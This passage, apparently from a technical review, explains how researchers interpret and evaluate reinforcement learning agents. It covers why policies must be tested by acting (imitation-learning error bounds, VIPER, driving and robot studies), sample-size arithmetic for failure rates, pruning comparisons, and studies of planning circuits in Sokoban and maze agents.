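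The experiment shows that the trap can arise in a network trained by a standard algorithm. It gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary agents, which seldom have to represent everything they need in two dimensions. When the team tried 16, 32 and 64 features, more dimensions improved returns, but the reversed ranking of the branches didn't appear at every scale.

A longer version of the task shows that poor performance is hard to attribute to superposition. The agent had to complete four stages and stayed at its current stage whenever it failed, so a weak agent saw little of the later stages. Letting agents with two-dimensional bottlenecks temporarily start from any stage raised their average final return from 0.47 to 1.23. But the same change also raised the return from −0.33 to 1.07 when the researchers froze the layers that form the features. The feature directions in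 those agents couldn't have changed, so the improvement must have come from later parts of the network and from the policy.

The results on public benchmarks have the same limitation. The team continued training two kinds of agent on a one-legged hopping robot, with a penalty on overlap between their internal representations:

| Agent | No penalty | Light penalty | Penalty ten times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
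| TD-MPC2 | 177 | 184 | 103 |
| SAC | 40 | 51 | 33 |

Reducing overlap slightly seems to have helped, but forcing it much lower did harm, as one would expect if most sharing is useful. Shi, Han and colleagues acknowledge that their gains on public tasks don't establish superposition as the cause, and leave the search for harmful superposition in ordinary agents to future work.

### Measuring overlap on the agent's own data

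Even if traps are rare, the example shows a problem with studying features using an agent's rollouts. In the network fitted only to S, features 1 and 2 lie on the same line, but they never occur together on S, and the network outputs every active value correctly. A researcher who measured interference on these rollouts would find none.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations would find a single direction for the task's two features. The researcher might reasonably name it "feature 1 or feature 2", or just "feature 1" if feature 2 were rare. That name would fit the agent's ordinary behaviour but not E, where the direction carries the sum of the two values. It would also be incomplete to say that the agent avoids E because E has a lower return, since the return is lower because the network has adapted to avoiding E.

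A behavioural clone of the S agent would learn from the same rollouts, so it could pack its features in the same way and be just as misleading to a researcher. That part of the problem comes from the narrow range of situations in the data. The feedback that keeps the agent on S comes from the agent's training, because this feedback occurs only when a policy learns from its own returns.

Shi, Han and colleagues could detect the interference because they knew which branch each agent avoided. They tested every PPO agent on 20,000 fresh observations from each branch, including the one it avoided. In an ordinary game, a trained agent avoids many situations, and the researcher doesn't know in advance which of them bring together two features that share a direction.

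## Why must an explanation of an agent be tested by letting it act?

Researchers usually test an explanation of a classifier by turning the explanation into a model they can run. They may delete every part of the network that the explanation treats as irrelevant, replace a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, or train a simpler model to copy the original. They then run the new model and the original on held-out data and measure how often their outputs agree. If two image classifiers agree on 99 percent of held-out pictures, they should agree on about 99 percent of similar pictures in use, because their outputs don't affect which picture comes next.

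An agent's held-out data are usually rollouts of the original network, so they leave out the states that network avoids. A simplified version may choose the same action at 99 percent of the recorded steps, but once it acts differently, it can reach states that aren't in the recording, even though the rules of the game are the same. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) warns against confusing this change in the states visited with a change in the rules.

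### How one wrong step can spoil a run

Suppose a simplified policy has a 1 percent chance of disagreeing with the original at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one disagreement is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A policy that agrees with the original on 99 percent of actions would leave the original's path in about 63 percent of 100-step runs if the disagreements were independent. If they were clustered, they would affect fewer runs but would still average one per run.

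The cost of leaving the path depends on the environment. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the quadratic limit on a clone's errors for runs of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the chance that the simplified policy disagrees at step t, measured on the states the original reaches at that step, and let ε be the average over all steps. Until the first disagreement, the two policies behave identically. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most εₜ, and from then on the simplified policy can lose at most 1 on each remaining step, so at most T in total. Adding up the possibilities gives

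extra cost ≤ ε₁T + ε₂T + … = T²ε

With ε at 1 percent and T at 100, the limit on the extra cost is 100, the same as if every step of the run were a mistake, so 99 percent agreement guarantees nothing. To guarantee an extra cost of at most 1, the policies would have to agree on 99.99 percent of steps.

The limit grows only linearly with T under two conditions from Ross and colleagues' paper on DAgger. The disagreement rate, ε, must be measured on states that the simplified policy itself reaches, and the original policy must be able to recover from any wrong action at a small cost, u. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If every mistake takes two steps to undo, the limit is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2. If one mistake can drop the agent into a pit, u can be as large as T, and the limit is quadratic again.

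| What a disagreement does | Expected loss in 100 steps at 1 percent disagreement |
|---|---|
| Costs one step and has no later effect | 1 |
| Costs at most two steps to undo | At most 2 |
| Makes every later output wrong until another error reverses it | About 29 |
| Costs that step and every later one | About 37 |

The third row is an example by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite to show that quadratic growth can happen. In the example, a network predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last output.

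*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that behavioural cloning can achieve linear growth without any practice if it trains on the logarithm of the probability given to the expert's action, uses the same weights at every step and copies a deterministic expert. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the clones relatively worse. But the main analysis assumes that the learner could represent the expert's policy, which is false for an explanation deliberately made simpler than the network. PPO agents also usually draw their actions at random, and the paper shows that quadratic growth can be unavoidable for random experts. The result is about how many demonstrations a clone needs, so it doesn't make a measured agreement of 99 percent any safer to rely on.

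### Letting the simplified policy collect the data

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger, in which the expert gives the action it would take in states the learner has reached, on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A clone, trained only to copy a human expert's recorded laps, didn't fall off any less often when it was given more laps, because the laps were all similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., clones often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance, so its recordings didn't show how to get over an obstacle from right next to it.

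Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used the same idea to turn networks into decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of simple questions, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle, and each path through the questions ends in an action. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

1. The current tree plays, and the program records the states it reaches. In the first round, the network plays instead.
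2. The network supplies its own action for each of those states.
3. The program draws a training sample from all the data so far, choosing each state in proportion to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), the gap between the network's value for the state and the value of the worst action there.
4. It fits a new tree to the sample.

After the last round, it keeps the best tree.

The weighting in step 3 focuses the tree on states where a mistake lowers the return most. For a perfect agent in the four-by-four room, the best action in the second square of the top row, just above the pit, has a value of 0.9. Stepping into the pit has a value of 0, so the weight is 0.9. In the starting corner, the worst action is to bump into a wall, which wastes one step and lowers the return from 0.59 to 0.53. The weight is 0.06, so VIPER would draw the square above the pit about 15 times as often as the corner for each recorded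 visit.

Bastani and colleagues also prove that ranking policies by agreement can put them in the wrong order. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The largest reward is through a side exit near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. The best policy walks left and takes the side exit. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the exit but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum.

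In Atari Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point. A tree made with ordinary DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. But even a 769-node tree is hard to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can trace the rules behind a single action in a deep tree but can't work through the tree in their heads.

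In a simpler version of Pong, a 31-node tree and the network it was meant to describe both played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues then used a program that searches for logical counterexamples and found a starting position from which the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not fail in that case, so the tree described it inaccurately despite their perfect scores. After the team added one node to the tree, the program proved that the tree could never lose.

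In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fit the first tree to data that the network generated, as in cloning. They let the tree act later, during pruning, by running it after each cut. Their most successful method counts how often the running tree uses each node, removes the least-used nodes, and restores them if the return drops too far. It needs this check because some rarely used nodes are essential.

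The first trees, with up to 1,024 end points, or leaves, show how much the result depends on the task:

| Task | Return of the network | Return of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

In LunarLander, the tree scored much higher than the network it was copying. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network may have been overfitted. Whatever the reason, the tree must behave differently from the network in ways that affect the score, so it would be a poor explanation of why the network scores only 149.

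A broader comparison also supports collecting data under the simplified policy. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared about 40,000 simplified policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. On classic control tasks and simulated robots, policies trained with DAgger scored higher than those trained by behavioral cloning.

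### Can a recording predict how well a car drives?

Letting a policy act takes time and can be dangerous, so researchers want to know when testing it on recordings is enough. Most of the evidence comes from driving models that copy an expert driver, much as a simplified policy copies an agent. An open-loop test compares the model's outputs with recorded driving, and a closed-loop test lets the model drive.

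Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer in a simulator and compared their steering errors on recordings with their success at reaching a destination. Among the better half of the models, the strength of the correlation was only 0.39 with ordinary recordings from a forward-facing camera. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate disturbances and the expert's recoveries from them, and to 0.77 when they also included cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side. The side views resemble what a car sees after turning off course, so they supply some of the states that ordinary recordings lack.

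Two of the driving models had similar average errors, but one completed most trips and the other crashed on every trip. The second drove well on straight roads but made brief, large errors in turns, which hardly affected its average. Choosing the best driver from a small group of models by mean squared error gave the right answer in 6 of 12 cases. Choosing by the number of frames on which the error exceeded a tenth of the correct steering angle gave the right answer in 10 of 12.

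These correlations probably understate the connection slightly. Each evaluation had only 25 trips, so a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Limiting the comparison to the better models also tends to weaken a correlation.

Newer work suggests that some open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving much better than others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for recent driving systems. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned and recorded paths did not correlate significantly with closed-loop driving. The paper gives the rank correlation as −0.36, although the figures in its table give about −0.14. Across eight systems, a score that checks the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving.

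That is a strong result for a test in which the system never controls the car, but eight systems is a small sample, and some rankings still changed between the open-loop and closed-loop tests. One very cautious system came third on the open-loop score but fifth in closed-loop driving, where it lost points for going too slowly. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model with the highest open-loop error was also the worst driver, but the model with the lowest error wasn't the best. Open-loop scores seem more useful for identifying very poor policies than for choosing between good ones.

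The most detailed evidence comes from *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), which trained four kinds of policy to put a ball in a basket with a real robot arm. It compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success rates in 930 real attempts. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96 percent of its attempts, the arm never left its resting position. The held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure, because the person giving them always moved the arm. When Cowling cut the idle seconds from the start of the training demonstrations, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70.

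The policies predicted different numbers of steps ahead, so some of their errors are hard to compare. SmolVLA and π0.5 predicted the same number and had almost equal errors, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 percent of attempts and π0.5 in 73 percent. When Cowling counted only attempts in which the arm moved, the rates were 71 and 73 percent. Across the SmolVLA networks, the held-out error also predicted success well once the arm had started. The recordings were informative about the part of the task they covered, but they didn't cover getting the arm to start, which accounted for almost all of the difference between the two policies.

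All these policies learned by imitation, so the gap between the two kinds of test comes from acting and doesn't require reinforcement learning.

### How many runs are enough?

A closed-loop test can still show very little if it is too short. The original CoinRun agent died on a buzzsaw in roughly 0.4 percent of levels. If a researcher estimates a failure rate p from n separate levels, the standard error is

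√(p(1 − p)/n)

If an agent fails on 0.4 percent of levels, a test on 10,000 levels has a standard error of 0.06 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate would usually fall between about 0.28 and 0.52 percent. With 100 levels, the standard error is 0.63 points, which is larger than the failure rate.

| True failure rate | Expected failures in 100 levels | Chance of no failures in 100 levels | Standard error with 10,000 levels |
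|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.4 | 67% | 0.06 points |
| 0.8% | 0.8 | 45% | 0.09 points |
| 12.8% | 12.8 | Almost zero | 0.33 points |

Even if an edit doubled the failure rate from 0.4 to 0.8 percent, a test on 100 levels would show no failures almost half the time. A researcher would need about 5,800 levels for each version of the agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5 percent significance level. The steps within a level don't count as separate observations, because each depends on the steps before it.

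Removing the buzzsaw feature raised buzzsaw deaths to 12.8 percent, an effect large enough to see in 100 levels. The larger sample was important for testing whether the edits affected other skills. With the edit for left-moving enemies, deaths from right-moving enemies also rose, to 0.97 percent. In 100 levels, a researcher would have had a 38 percent chance of seeing no deaths from right-moving enemies and might have concluded that the edit affected only how the agent handled left-moving ones.

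A perfect score warrants the same caution. Bastani and colleagues tested their simple Pong network in 50 runs, and a policy that lost 6 percent of its games would still win all 50 about one time in 20.

Testing an agent on more levels doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Two agents trained in the same way from different random seeds may fail at different rates or use different mechanisms. In Cowling's study, four SmolVLA networks trained on the same 200 demonstrations had held-out errors within about 1 percent of each other. But when each network was given ten attempts, the arms they controlled started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of them.

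Suppose the true failure rates of separately trained agents have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points around an average of 0.4 percent. Testing one agent on 10,000 levels then estimates that average with a standard error of 0.21 points, and testing it on a million levels only reduces the error to 0.20. Testing five agents on 2,000 levels each, still 10,000 in total, reduces the error to 0.11. A researcher should therefore test several networks to support a claim about what a training method usually produces, but should test a single network on many levels if the claim is only about that network.

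### Agreement, return and cause of failure

Researchers can measure whether a simplified or edited policy takes the same actions and earns the same return as the original, and whether it fails for the reasons the explanation predicts.

Action agreement is the most direct measure of whether one policy copies another, and it is more informative when measured on states the simplified policy has reached than on a recording. But it counts a harmless disagreement the same as a fatal one, as in the corridor example. It can also penalize good alternatives. If an obstacle can be passed equally well on either side, a simplified policy that always chooses the opposite side from the original will have low agreement but the same return. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of driving systems, lists this among the reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree.

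Return gives more weight to the decisions that matter, but it can stay high after the mechanism an explanation describes has been removed. The CoinRun agent can finish ordinary levels just by running to the far end. If a researcher removed its coin feature and return didn't drop, they couldn't tell whether the agent had never used the feature, had another way to detect coins, or didn't need to detect them.

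A large edit can also lower return by damaging the agent in general, so random edits of the same size are a useful comparison.

Recording the cause of each failure, as in the CoinRun edits, comes closest to testing a mechanism, because general damage to the agent would probably raise other kinds of death too. But someone has to decide what counts as the cause. In the CoinRun death where an enemy hid a buzzsaw, the agent's lack of memory was partly to blame. *Understanding RL Vision* adds that unlucky random actions often contribute to failures. It is reasonable to count such a death as a buzzsaw death, but it doesn't show that the agent failed to recognize a visible saw.

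A rise in one cause of death can also make others look rarer, because an agent killed by one danger can't meet those further along. When Hilton and colleagues made buzzsaws invisible, deaths from enemies fell from 0.28 to 0.10 percent, but the agent had probably not become better at avoiding enemies. Dividing each kind of death by the number of times the agent met that danger would remove much of this effect.

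### Steering a robot

Häon, Stocking and colleagues used both open-loop and closed-loop tests in a study of robots, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). They looked for units associated with words such as "fast", "slow" and "up". Each unit in the layers they studied adds a fixed vector to the network's activations, in an amount that depends on the input. They worked out which output words each vector would make more likely, grouped units with related words, and held the units in a group at a constant strength while the model controlled a robot.

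In simulation, researchers steered the model OpenVLA on ten long tasks, with ten runs per task for each setting. The robot's gripper moved 27.73 percent farther on average with the "fast" units than with the "slow" ones, and 148.54 percent farther in the most extreme setting. The effect ranged from negligible to large. The test was closed-loop because each steered movement changed the next camera image, and the difference persisted despite this feedback.

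The team steered a second model, π0-FAST, while it used a physical arm to move a toy penguin into a basket. Over ten runs per setting, steering the "low" units produced the lowest paths, but steering the "high" units had little effect. Steering random units also changed little, which is evidence that the meaning of the "low" units mattered.

The physical test of speed, by contrast, was open-loop. At every step, the program calculated what the model would do with the "slow" units, with the "fast" units and without steering, but the arm carried out only the unsteered action. The "slow" units produced the smallest proposed movements, and the "fast" units produced movements close to the unsteered model's. The test shows that the units changed the model's output in situations the ordinary policy had reached, but not whether a slowed arm would have stayed slow, stopped partway or missed the toy.

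Both speed tests measured movement, not task success. An arm that moves 28 percent farther may finish sooner, or it may overshoot and knock the object over. The results support the claim that the "fast" and "slow" units affect motion in simulation. To claim that the units control speed in a useful sense, the team would also need to report how often the steered robot completed its task and how it failed.

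## Are agents harder to interpret, or only less studied?

Researchers have explained the workings of far fewer agents than classifiers or language models. This may be because agents are harder to interpret or because fewer people have tried, and the number of successes doesn't show which. A better test is to compare an agent with a supervised network that differs only in how it was trained.

### What a fair comparison needs

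A fair comparison needs an agent and a supervised network that have the same architecture and do the same task equally well. Performance matters because a bad policy can be easy to explain. An agent that always heads for the top right corner of a maze follows a simpler rule than one that finds the cheese wherever it is. A behavioural clone, which is a supervised network trained to copy an agent's actions, comes closest to meeting these conditions. Researchers would also have to choose a measure of interpretability in advance, such as how well each network still performs after they delete everything their explanation treats as irrelevant.

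Even keeping the architecture the same can be difficult. *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks* (2025) used networks with three hidden layers of 32 units for both training methods, but gave them different activation functions, which determine how each unit responds to its input. Periodic functions made the behavioural clones much more accurate but brought no similar benefit to the reinforcement learning agents. Any difference between the features of these networks could therefore come from the activation function or the training method. Using the same function for both would probably put one method at a disadvantage.

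Other comparisons don't directly answer the question. *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021) found that networks trained by reinforcement, supervised and unsupervised learning had different representations, but different representations aren't necessarily harder to interpret. The traffic study by Jeon and colleagues included a PPO model and a cloned one, but the two received different inputs.

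Neel Nanda describes a more direct test in *200 COP in MI: Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, a list of open research problems. A researcher would distill an agent into a second network, identify the copy's circuits (groups of connected parts that together carry out some job), and look for the same circuits in the agent. Nanda guesses that the circuits will be similar, but that the agent will also contain "vestigial organs" that were useful early in training and are now obsolete. The closest experiment so far compared how much researchers can prune the two kinds of network.

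### Pruning agents and their clones

Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated three steps:

1. Train the network and keep the version that performs best.
2. Remove the 20 percent of its weights that are closest to zero.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their values before training, and train again.

About 11 percent of the weights are left after ten rounds of pruning, and about 1 percent after 20. The team pruned PPO agents this way, along with clones that learned to match a trained expert's action probabilities on the expert's own rollouts. They averaged results over 15 runs each for Acrobot and Cart-Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and over ten runs for each of four simulated robots. In every task, the agents' returns began to fall earlier in pruning than the clones'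 did.

Vischer and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs more weights because the agent has to explore, its data shift, and its training signal is poorer. They did not separate these causes. The clone does get a richer training signal, since it receives the expert's probability for every action in each recorded state, whereas PPO gets a noisy advantage estimate for only the action the agent took.

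The result is better evidence about learning a policy than about carrying it out. Each pruned network trains again from the beginning, so a sparse agent must discover a good policy with few weights, while a sparse clone only has to copy an existing policy. When a sparse clone plays well, its few weights are evidently enough to carry out a good policy, so the agent may need its extra weights only while it is learning.

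A network that tolerates more pruning is not necessarily easier to interpret. Five thousand weights that implement a few separate rules could be easier to explain than 500 weights in a network where every unit serves several purposes. In their neuron-splitting experiment, Kong and colleagues made neurons less ambiguous without changing the number of weights.

The same study also found that pruning made agents easier to interpret in one respect, by removing some of their inputs. In a grid game with coins, poison and two patrolling enemies, the network received 1,200 inputs, one for each kind of object at each position. Pruning removed the inputs for enemies at positions they could never reach. In a simplified Space Invaders, it kept the inputs for enemy bullets only at positions one step from hitting the agent. In Cart-Pole, it kept the pole's angle and angular velocity and removed the cart's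 position and speed. Unpruned networks trained on only the remaining inputs also learned these tasks, which is good evidence that those inputs were sufficient.

Pruning a supervised digit classifier removed the pixels around the edge of the picture in much the same way, so these results give no sign that an agent's first layer is less readable. But pruning shows only which inputs a network needs, not what its later layers do with them. The results also depend on the initial weights. Under a common scheme, layers with many inputs start with smaller weights, so pruning removes those weights first whether or not the inputs matter.

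### Reading a plan off the board

Researchers have come closest to explaining a whole agent in Sokoban, a game where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push may make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network for such tasks. Its three recurrent convolutional layers run three times before each move, and each layer has 32 channels laid out as grids that match the board. The agent is model-free, so it has no built-in simulation of the game for trying out moves. Yet it behaves as if it plans. For example, its solve rate rises by 4.7 percent when the network processes the first observation ten times before moving.

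Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside such an agent. They gave each square two labels: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either label could be "never". They took the labels from the agent's later moves.

For each layer, a linear probe with 160 weights predicted a square's label from the 32 activations there, and did far better than a probe on the raw board. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network apparently stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved during the wait, as one would expect if the network was still working on its plan.

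To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations g at selected squares:

g′ = g + w

Here w is the probe's direction for a label. The team added the direction for "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates on 200 levels of each type, with edits from random probes for comparison.

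| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. For the agent's route in the third layer, five random probes had a mean success rate of 28 percent with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so at least one must have worked in more than 60 percent of levels. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short route can drive the agent off it. The box results in the third layer are more convincing, because random edits almost never produced them.

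### From the plan to the mechanism

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read another DRC agent's plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and labelled 59 as path channels, most of which correspond to a single direction. When a "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes from the same square.

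The team then erased the information that groups of channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing it from the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing it from the other 37 channels cut the rate by 10.5 percent. Erasing it from a random 37 of the path channels still cut the rate by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

They also tried to get the agent to make a different move by editing channels according to their labels. Editing the box channels worked 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for probe directions. For channels that track the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. Editing the channels that hold the next move worked 99.7 percent of the time, but this is less impressive because the network's output layers read the move directly from those channels.

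Because each path channel has a clear meaning, the researchers could work out much of the planning process from the weights that connect the channels:

1. Filters that respond to boxes and targets activate a few path squares next to them.
2. Other filters extend these paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They continue straight more readily than they turn.
3. Walls produce negative activations. The same filters carry these back along a blocked path and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative.
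4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The team tested this account. If negative activations cause the agent to abandon blocked paths, making them positive should stop it from doing so. The change stopped it in 85.1 percent of the cases tested for the long-term channels, but in only 48.9 percent for the short-term ones, where negative activations also have other uses.

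The account also implies that the agent has no direct preference for short routes. It usually takes them because a short path connects a box to its target sooner. The researchers started the network with a 13-square path and a 7-square path partly drawn, each two squares from completion, and it chose the longer one. When they left the longer path three squares from completion, it chose the shorter one.

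Understanding the mechanism also led to a repair. On boards larger than those used in training, the activations faded before a path was complete. Suppose each extension passes on 90 percent of the activation, so about 21 percent remains after 15 squares. Multiplying the filters by 1.2 raises the 90 percent to 108 percent, and the signal no longer fades. With this change, the real agent solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares. Before, it had failed on those larger than 15 by 15. A factor of 1.4 could make the activations chaotic, which is consistent with their growing too quickly.

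Four agents trained from other random seeds had similar channels and filters, but the explanation is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels, and can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. To simplify their analysis, they also ignored a second memory store in each layer, although replacing its contents with averages cut performance by 21 percent.

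### One activation out of 32,768

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a convolutional network with 3.5 million weights that steers a mouse through mazes. PPO trained it in mazes where the cheese was always within a 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top right. A statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the top-right corner, correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would.

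The researchers looked at activations with the cheese in different places and found that 11 of the 128 channels in a middle layer tracked its position. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

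The researchers could often redirect the mouse by raising a single activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 in the layer. They measured this control by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the n moves that lead straight to the chosen square:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

On 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average probability of 0.647 per move, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. If each move on a ten-move path had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would follow the whole path only about 3 percent of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour.

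Moving the real cheese to the chosen square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the team didn't find. Mini and colleagues also computed the difference between the activations with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They identified channels for the cheese but none for the corner.

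Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had less success with a maze agent from the same source. They could recognize walls, paths and corners in the first layer's activations, but found deeper layers increasingly hard to interpret by eye. Their saliency maps suggested that the agent might be using the corner as a waypoint to the cheese. But when they started the mouse in the corner, the probability that it would move towards the cheese was below 10 percent.

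### What made these successes possible

In both games, the agent sees the whole board, so researchers know what information it has and can change one detail at a time. If the agent saw only part of the board, researchers would also have to find out what it had inferred about the rest, as they usually would for a robot with a camera. The DRC is recurrent, so memory alone isn't the obstacle.

The researchers also had simulators that could produce thousands of episodes and any level they designed. Bush and colleagues drew 25 levels of each type by hand and turned them into 200 by rotation and reflection. Researchers can do the same for any agent in an editable simulator, but not for one that operates live websites. Sokoban is also deterministic, so a plan can be a fixed list of moves. In a game of chance, a good plan has to include responses to different outcomes, which can't be represented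 by one direction per square.

When an agent has only a few possible moves, researchers can easily label its actions and count how often an edit changes them. Robots move continuously, but researchers can divide their movements into categories, as Ahmed and colleagues did. The advantage therefore seems to carry over to robots fairly well, though the division loses some detail.

Sokoban's visible plans may be its hardest advantage to reproduce in other environments. Every push happens at a particular square, and convolutional layers preserve the layout of the board, so researchers can display the network's plan as arrows on a map. A plan to save fuel or wear down an opponent has no such location. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a small Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban agent with a different architecture, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic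 environment. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other networks and games may produce different algorithms.

These agents were promising subjects. Guez and colleagues had already shown that the DRC behaved like a planner, and Mini and colleagues chose the maze agent partly because its environment is easy to visualize. The studies show that researchers can understand some agents in detail, but they give little evidence of how often an attempt on an arbitrary agent would succeed.

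### Are small agents easier than language models?

Some researchers expect small convolutional agents to be easier to interpret than language models. The maze network has a twentieth as many weights as Pythia-70M, which is small for a language model. A convolutional filter also does the same thing at every position, so one explanation covers the whole board. The Sokoban results support this view. Taufeeque and colleagues consider their description of the Sokoban network the most detailed of any network of its complexity. They argue that studies of language models have mostly explained simpler algorithms, and that researchers have explained the weights of only a small part of the image classifier InceptionV1.

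Small convolutional networks aren't always easy to interpret. Feature visualization mostly failed on the CoinRun agent, perhaps because its game was too uniform. Nanda notes that small language models have generally been easier to interpret than larger ones, while small image models have been harder. Small agents that process images may also be harder to interpret than larger ones.

Comparing agents with language models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the networks also differ in size, architecture and task. A small agent could be easier to interpret than a language model but still harder than a supervised model trained to imitate that agent.

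### Attention and tools

Agents have almost certainly received less attention than supervised models. Nanda could point to only two main papers that tried to reverse-engineer systems trained by reinforcement learning, and Mini and colleagues also report far less work on policy networks than on other models. According to *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, researchers have used mechanistic methods mainly on supervised networks. They have often probed AlphaZero and similar programs for concepts, but model-free agents less often. The available software reflects these priorities, since a library Nanda recommends works immediately with GPT-style language models but takes some effort to adapt to other architectures.

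If agents were less well understood only because they have been studied less, a modest amount of work on them should produce results comparable to those for supervised networks. That has happened in Sokoban. Nanda suggested looking for evidence of planning in a small agent of the kind that Guez and colleagues trained, and a few researchers have since found the agent's plan, changed it and explained much of how the network constructs it.

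Difficulty can also cause neglect, since researchers tend to choose problems they expect to make progress on. Nanda, who admitted to being an expert on language models and not on reinforcement learning, expected agents to be "even harder" to reverse-engineer than ordinary networks. In the same list, Nanda advises beginners to choose discrete moves, a fully observed environment and the smallest network that works. The Sokoban and maze studies largely meet these conditions, so they don't show how much more attention would achieve where the conditions are missing.

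More study could at least settle whether training by reward makes a network harder to interpret, and the Sokoban agent is now a good subject for the test that Nanda proposed. Researchers could train clones of the same design and see whether they develop the same path channels and filters. The competition between directions doesn't look like a vestigial organ, because it took its final form within the first 1 percent of training and then only grew stronger. The 21 unlabelled channels are better candidates. If clones that play equally well had about as many unlabelled channels, reinforcement learning would probably not be the reason that nobody can interpret them.

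## Do the same difficulties hold for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Most of the agents discussed so far started from random weights and learned a single game, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. Developers first pretrain it on a vast, fixed collection of text. They then usually fine-tune it on example answers, which is also supervised learning, before training it by reinforcement learning. Many then run the finished model in a loop with tools, where, for example, it reads a web page, writes an action and reads the resulting page.

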